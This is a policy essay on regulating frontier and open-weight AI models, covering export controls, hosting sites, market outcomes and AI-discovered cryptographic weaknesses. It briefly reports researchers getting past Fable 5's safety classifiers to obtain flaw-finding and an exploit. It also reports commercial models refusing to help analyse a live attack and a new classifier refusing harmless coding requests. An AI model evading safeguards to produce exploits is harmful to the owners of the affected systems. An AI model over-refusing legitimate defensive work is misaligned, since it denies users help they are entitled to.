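| Models covered | Closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks | All general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duties | None, but developers can offer up to 30 days' access | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; above the threshold, also testing, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and protecting the weights | A public report on each new model and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days; large developers must also publish a safety framework |
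| Open-weight models | Exempt | Exempt from some paperwork, but only below the threshold | Not exempt |
| Largest fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it and can order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Neither the EU nor California requires a developer to get permission before release.

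Both laws set their thresholds by training computation because a developer can estimate it before anyone tests the model. At the chip speed and rental price assumed in the estimate of DeepSeek R1's cost, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $22 million and 10²⁶ about $225 million. R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds, yet it matched a leading closed model on one general index within about four months.

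The Commission can deal with this by applying the stricter duties to a model below the threshold, for example because it has many users. California added a revenue test, so only developers that earn more than $500 million a year have to publish a safety framework. This spares start-ups, but a company's revenue is a poor guide to the danger of a model that anyone can download. Moonshot, for example, almost certainly earned less than $500 million in 2025.

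New York has also passed a law on frontier models. In June, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported on a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would create federal AI rules and temporarily override certain state laws.

### Who may use the strongest closed models?

A closed developer can release a model in stages, which gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos first to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, with few safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests.

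Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what happened next. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code to exploit a flaw. On 12 June the government forbade Anthropic to let foreign nationals use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

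Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and all eight that it asked to write the exploit succeeded, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong incentive to make the report look minor. But if the results are right, the order took a useful service away from millions of people without removing the ability that had alarmed the government.

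Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The controls ended on 30 June. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

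The export rules can also affect the developer's customers, so an order to one developer can change practices at thousands of businesses. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a company may need to control any internal tool or software agent that sends requests to a restricted model, and to consider which of its foreign employees can use it.

Also in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme with industry to find and fix software flaws. CNBC's sources said the government would use the programme to decide which companies could have new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official said that the government approves nothing and that companies decide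 when and how widely to release. Both accounts can be accurate, because a developer is likely to agree to a voluntary request from a government that can shut off its best model in a day.

These controls pass the first three chokepoint tests better than any other in the stack, but the supply of substitutes weakens them. Moonshot published Kimi K3 only two weeks after the controls on Fable 5 ended. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, warned that other countries wouldn't follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

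This power is also easy to misuse. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A government that can switch off a developer's models for safety reasons could threaten to do so for other reasons, and the 2 June order gives developers no right they can enforce in court.

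### Sites that host open-weight models

Most people download open-weight models from a few websites, and the largest is Hugging Face, an American company. A government could order Hugging Face to remove a model, but anyone could still get the same file from another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China. Hugging Face can count downloads, but it can't see what people do with their copies. For these reasons, Tom's Hardware thought an outright American ban would be nearly impossible to enforce.

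Companies that run open-weight models for customers who lack the hardware to run them themselves are easier to supervise, since a government could make these companies check customers or block some uses.

American officials have considered using both kinds of host for oversight. Axios reported an early proposal to let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

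Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the argument in July. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the best Chinese models. Four days later, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration was defending open models in general while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's work by distillation. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that officials also discussed sanctions and barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models, but backed off after Silicon Valley protested.

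By mid-October the US government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) instead describes a mixture of purchasing bans, technical defences and support for American open models. The technical defences include Anthropic's limits on how users can edit conversation history, which make it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Support for American open models has been uneven. Congress has advanced a bill to promote them (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, The Star, 2026), but the White House's August list of critical technologies does not mention open weights (*The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, Stan, 2026).

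The Entity List would have been a weak tool in any case. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has been on it since January 2025. American companies need a licence to sell controlled technology to Zhipu, but anyone can still download its models.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

Moonshot tried to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 points).

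Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, and a short extra training run can make it answer. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text useful for making biological weapons out of a small model's training data. The model resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text, but it could still use dangerous information included in a request.

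Moonshot acted voluntarily and accepted a worse score on one test, which is more than most rules now require of it. The UK's AI Security Institute still found Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could download from 4 November, about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5, one of the two models that the American government had restricted in June. Hacking may be harder to address than biology because it draws on ordinary programming skill, which customers want and Moonshot would not remove.

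### The companies that use the models

Deployers are the organisations that use a model in their own products or work. Existing law covers much of what they do. For example, an American who is refused a loan has a right to know the specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision.

Rules written for AI are behind schedule. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to have people supervise it and to keep records, among other duties. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the United States, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, Pillsbury reported.

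On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Its examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb uses modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, on servers in the United States, for an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer.

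The chairmen compare this with Huawei. American phone companies kept buying its cheap equipment after Congress issued a warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen add that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast because people can alter it, rename it and build it into other products.

The comparison with Huawei fits the models' hidden spread better than dependence on the supplier. Huawei could stop maintaining its equipment, but Alibaba can't withdraw a copy on Airbnb's servers, and Airbnb can switch models with much less work than replacing a network. Dependence would come from wanting the next version. The chairmen report that newer licences require some large companies to negotiate terms and that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

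Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports 12 recommendations, including an American programme to build open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Smalley also reports a call for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would address the biggest gap in supervising deployers, which is that a regulator, and sometimes the company itself, may not know which model a product contains.

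The chairmen also argue that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking. They cite a September report by an American developer that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld as too dangerous five months earlier. That lag is in line with other estimates, so it hardly shows a sudden change, but it does mean that anyone could now download something close to the ability Anthropic had withheld. The chairmen estimate that stripping out the model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

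According to public reports, an attacker targeted several South Korean banks and other financial companies in late September and early October, using a free Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Lists of models and purchasing bans would help a bank check its own software, but they would not have stopped this attacker, who had no need to sell a product or win a contract.

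## What would each outcome leave for oversight to act on?

If a few companies keep control of frontier models, governments can supervise those companies. If anyone can download a comparable model, governments have to work through the organisations that host and use models, and make good use of the months before each new ability spreads. The US government is in one of these periods now, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

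### Six outcomes

Five of the six outcomes below resemble what happened with earlier technologies. In the sixth, the leading developers widen their lead over everyone else. Several outcomes could hold at once, since models with last year's abilities may be free to copy while only three companies offer this year's.

AI models could become like web browsers, free to use but with a few organisations deciding how they develop. The signs would be that phones and office software include a good model at no extra charge, and that most developers build on one or two published model families. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, argues that leading firms publish models as a market strategy and can keep influence over the businesses that build on them. Governments could then act through whoever issues new versions or chooses the default model, but they would no longer see most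 use, because many copies would run on users' own machines.

Licences also give the makers of free models some control. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) notes that Kimi K3's licence requires inference services with more than $20 million in revenue to sign a separate agreement, and that GLM-5.3's requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. Courts have not tested many of these terms, and criminals would ignore them.

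Free and paid models could instead exist side by side, as PostgreSQL and Oracle do. Closed developers would charge much higher prices and keep a steady share of spending, and customers who had built their work around one model would rarely leave. Regulators could supervise the closed developers, the hosting companies and the organisations that use models on other people. They would know little about a company running an open-weight model on its own servers unless it had to keep records. Services that route requests to models, such as OpenRouter, could become a new chokepoint. Stripe, a payments company, agreed in August to buy OpenRouter, according to Mozilla, and OpenRouter's owner can see which models thousands of customers use.

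If AI followed the cloud market, it would end up with three or four profitable suppliers. For that to happen, developers would have to keep wide margins after the computing shortage ends and keep their customers when a competitor cuts prices. Nearly every chokepoint would remain. The suppliers could scan requests and close accounts, and regulators could inspect them as the EU inspects its critical technology suppliers. But so many hospitals and banks would depend on each supplier that no government could credibly threaten to shut one down.

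A licensed monopoly, as in electricity, would become more likely if the cost of staying at the frontier grew faster than the market. The clearest sign would be a government granting one or two developers exclusive rights or controlling their prices. The US government has done neither, but some of its recent dealings with developers resemble licensing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, on the commitments that frontier developers made in a "White House Accord". The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes possible rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research. A licence could give officials access to a developer's accounts, tests and customer records. But if there were only one supplier, officials would have no competitor to compare it with,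 and the company might come to control its regulator.

AI would follow the precedent of encryption, the hardest one for governments, if open-weight models matched new closed ones within weeks, on private tests as well as public ones, and versions that run on home computers came soon after. Orders to developers and hosting companies would then achieve little. Overseers would have to act where an attacker needs something from somebody else. Someone who wants to make a virus may have to order DNA, and DNA manufacturers can check their customers. A fraudster needs a bank account to receive the money, but an attack on badly maintained software may require neither DNA nor a bank account.

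If the leaders pulled away, open-weight models would fall more than a year behind and stay that far behind for several generations. Governments would have only one or two developers to supervise, and those developers' data centres would be too large to hide. But most current rules apply when a developer releases a model or shares it with partners, and a leader might gain most from a model it kept for its own research. California makes large developers report on the risks of internal use, but inspectors would need to see the models themselves. A government might also hesitate to punish a company whose technology its armed forces relied on.

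| Outcome | Whom can an overseer compel? | What can that party see? | What can it stop? | What gets past it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers: free models, few maintainers | Maintainers and firms that choose defaults | Downloads and updates, but little use | New versions and default placement | Old copies, which need no updates |
| Databases: free and paid models | Closed developers, hosts and deployers | Requests to closed and hosted models | Accounts and particular uses | Models on private servers |
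| Cloud: a few profitable suppliers | The suppliers | Nearly all requests | Accounts and new releases | Foreign suppliers and older open-weight models |
| Electricity: a licensed monopoly | One company | Its accounts, tests and requests | Releases, prices and uses | Models that run abroad |
| Encryption: anyone can copy | Deployers and sellers of things attackers need | Purchases and payments, but not the model | Particular transactions | Attacks that need nothing from anyone |
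| Leaders pull away | One or two developers and their chip suppliers | Everything about their own models | Releases, and internal use if the law covers it | Work that a developer hides from inspectors |

### Lead time as a policy window

Even if every new ability eventually spreads, governments and defenders can prepare in the meantime. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* defines it as the period between when an ability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible.

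A closed developer may have a model for months before releasing it, so defenders can have more time than the published open-weight lag if the developer tells them early. Their usable time is the developer's private lead plus the open-weight lag, minus any delay in telling them. For example, if a developer discovers an ability three months before release, tells defenders two months later, and an open-weight model matches the ability six months after release, defenders have seven months (3 + 6 − 2).

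In that time the developer can run its model on widely used software and send the flaws it finds to the people who can fix them. Governments can help through programmes such as Gold Eagle. They can also warn the owners of exposed systems, set deadlines for upgrades and decide who gets early access. But the window is long enough only if fixes reach the machines that need them before it closes. *Project Glasswing*'s members had about five months with Mythos before an open-weight model reportedly caught up. A large software company could do a lot in that time, but a small hospital might not have installed even the previous update.

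*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, but warns that defenders often adopt new tools more slowly. Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned on 27 August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

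Holding back a model can also slow defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models this trade-off, describes an example from Hugging Face. The company wanted to analyse material from a live attack, but closed commercial models refused to help, so it ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A well-funded attacker might have found a substitute just as quickly.

### The weaknesses found in encryption

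On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected methods, explain how the attacks worked or say when the weaknesses were found.

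NIST, the US standards agency, has already approved new methods to replace the old ones. Mathematicians designed these methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, to withstand future quantum computers. They rest on different mathematics, and the two companies said the weaknesses did not affect the new methods. The hard part is replacing the old methods in a huge number of websites, phones and machines.

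*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' guesses about which cryptographic methods are weak. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular cryptography library, inferred from the methods the NSA wanted removed that an ordinary computer might be able to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, which many websites use to set up secure connections. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve was "broken", but he added that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

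The table below estimates when somebody could find the same weaknesses with a downloaded model, applying three lag estimates to three starting dates. The shortest lag is 64 days, which Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index. The middle one is Epoch AI's six to seven months for hacking, and the longest is ten months, the top of the range for private tests.

| When the lag starts | 64 days | 6 to 7 months | 10 months |
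|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2026, when Anthropic published earlier attacks found with AI | 30 September 2026 | Late January to late February 2027 | Late May 2027 |
| 2 December 2026, when the government announced the new discoveries | 4 February 2027 | Early June to early July 2027 | Early October 2027 |
| 26 March 2027, if the models go on sale 114 days after the announcement | 29 May 2027 | Late September to late October 2027 | Late January 2028 |

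The July date is a guess at the earliest plausible start. By then, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in a proposed signature method called HAWK and in a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. No system in use was affected, and the models that made the later discoveries were probably stronger. The 114-day delay comes from Cloutier and colleagues, who suggested it for Fable 5.

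These dates also assume that open-weight models will gain this ability about as quickly as they gain others. None of the estimates covers cryptography, and open-weight models could take longer to catch up in research mathematics than in ordinary hacking. The dates assume, too, that somebody with a good enough model will look for the weaknesses and can afford the computing. Even if they find one, the attack may work on paper but be too expensive to carry out.

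Other things could shorten the window. A researcher who knows a weakness exists can concentrate on finding it, and the NSA's list of methods to remove offers clues about where to look. A foreign developer or intelligence agency with a strong private model wouldn't have to wait for an open-weight one. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs".

The two companies plan to move their own systems to the new cryptography in the first half of 2027. If they finished on 30 June, they would clearly be in time in three of the table's nine cases and finish at about the right moment in a fourth. Government plans are much slower. President Trump's June 2026 order gave federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on encryption keys, until 2031 to replace their digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish (Matishak and Martin 2026,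 *Feds*). Even the latest date in the table is almost two years before 2030. NIST has since promised a faster timetable, Soghoian reports.

Some information is already at risk because, according to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted messages to read later. If a hospital sends a patient's records using an old key-agreement method in March 2027 and upgrades in June, anyone who recorded the March transfer can decrypt it once an attack works. Attackers can't use forged signatures until an attack works, so it makes sense to replace key-agreement methods first.

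Browser makers could speed up the change by refusing old certificates, as they did over 19 months with Symantec's. The same schedule starting in December 2026 would end in July 2028, after every date in the table. Browser makers could move faster if they were willing to break more websites.

The transition had begun before these discoveries, so defenders already have work to build on. Willison (2026) quotes a comment that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because standards bodies are still choosing the replacements. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to change methods quickly as the real measure of readiness. This seems right because the new methods could prove weak too. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new standards.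 Outside cryptographers judged that it did not threaten systems in use, but Anthropic said its long-term confidence in such lattices had fallen.

The US government could coordinate the response because it had two American companies to deal with. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' cryptography research and had proposed rules for any that continued, including a "first look" at the findings. He thinks stopping the research is unwise and won't work, and that secrecy has caused panic. Secrecy protects a method attackers haven't found, but it also keeps owners of ordinary systems from judging which to fix first. If a dozen developers in several countries had made the discovery, the NSA would have had little chance of keeping it secret.

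### What should governments try to control?

Some people would focus oversight on chips, because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones. They can point to nuclear weapons, which governments have had some success in controlling because bombs need enriched uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* uses the same history as a warning. Controlling uranium took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and model weights are far easier to copy than uranium is to enrich. Supporters of chip controls can reply that the controls only need to slow others down. If a chip shortage lengthened a six-month lag to nine months, defenders would have 50% more time. That benefit will shrink as Chinese chips improve.

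Regulating the largest developers has a different advantage because they usually see a dangerous ability first. The December discoveries support this approach, since the two companies reported the weaknesses before anyone is known to have exploited them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) objects that controlling what developers build becomes less feasible as their number grows, and that it blocks good uses along with harmful ones. Other countries also have to worry about losing access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) considers a country whose attackers have frontier models while another state's export decision cuts off its defenders. This came close to happening after the American order of June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its two strongest models worldwide.

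A supporter can answer that strict duties are needed only for the roughly three developers that reach a dangerous ability first. The rules could also loosen as defences improve. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) weighs the danger of publishing a model against the harm a society can absorb, so the same model could be too dangerous in one year and acceptable in another. An open-weight model that could break elliptic-curve cryptography would be a serious danger in 2027, but much less of one after most systems had stopped using it.

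Narayanan, who co-wrote *Up the Stack*, takes a third position with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations are slow to reorganise their work. They think it is hard to keep models away from criminals, and that concentrating AI in a few guarded companies creates single points of failure. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks arrive. For example, they would rely on email filters and secure devices to stop AI-written phishing, because a model writing an email often lacks the context to identify fraud. They also want governments to require incident reports and help defenders adopt AI.

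The most serious problem with their position is that defences may take longer to build than a new ability takes to spread. The reply is that control only postpones the problem, because unprepared defenders will face the same attackers once the lag has passed. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that making good use of the lag is both more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to prevent the spread. The reply is persuasive for software, where someone can usually write a fix within days and the hard part is getting people to install it. It is weaker for biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine can take longer than the whole lag, which is a reason to restrict dangerous biological abilities more tightly than hacking. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends using preparation to reinforce the rules on developers, not to replace them.

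Another argument for open models is that they protect against concentrated power. Lambert asks in his lecture how anyone can trust one group to govern the technology safely. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June illustrates this worry, since customers would have kept any model they had downloaded. But publishing a model does not distribute the chips and money needed to train the next one, and Foster warns that openness can strengthen the firms that practise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

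Defenders of open models can reply that even a model six months behind limits what a dominant company can charge or refuse to do. But this protection would weaken if the leaders pulled further ahead, which is also when their power would be greatest.

### Competition law and the number of suppliers

Competition authorities generally want more suppliers, while safety officials find it easier to supervise a few. If each frontier developer independently had a 2% chance every year of releasing a dangerous model without proper tests, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be 1 − 0.98^n for n developers, or about 6% with three, 18% with ten and 64% with fifty. The 2% is invented, and the real figure might change with the number of competitors. A price war could leave developers with less money for testing, but a monopoly might become careless because its customers had nowhere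 else to go.

Relying on a few suppliers has its own dangers. One developer's mistake can reach nearly every customer at once, as Amazon's fault in Virginia did, and a government that relies on the developer may be slow to punish it. The NSA and two other American agencies said on 2 December that the administration was bringing AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers together to protect the country's digital systems. Such close cooperation could help the government respond quickly, but it could also give those companies influence over the rules they and their competitors must follow.

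Much of competition policy avoids the conflict. When regulators end fees for leaving a cloud or ban exclusive defaults, customers can switch suppliers more easily, but no additional company becomes able to train a frontier model. The conflict is sharper when a remedy would make a dominant developer share its weights, or when a government pays for open-weight competitors. Safety officials should have a say in those cases, because publishing weights, unlike a merger, cannot be undone.

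Competition law can also hinder safety agreements. If three developers agreed to delay a dangerous type of model, they would be competitors agreeing to limit what they sell, which the law normally forbids. A government could order the delay itself, or approve a narrow agreement in advance and publish its terms so that the companies couldn't use it to keep prices high.

Safety rules can also reduce competition, as electricity companies understood when they backed state regulation that protected them from new competitors. If the rules depended on what a model can do, a new company could enter the market and take on the same duties as established developers when it reached the frontier. The cost of testing would still be hardest on small developers, but a publicly funded testing institute could take over much of it.
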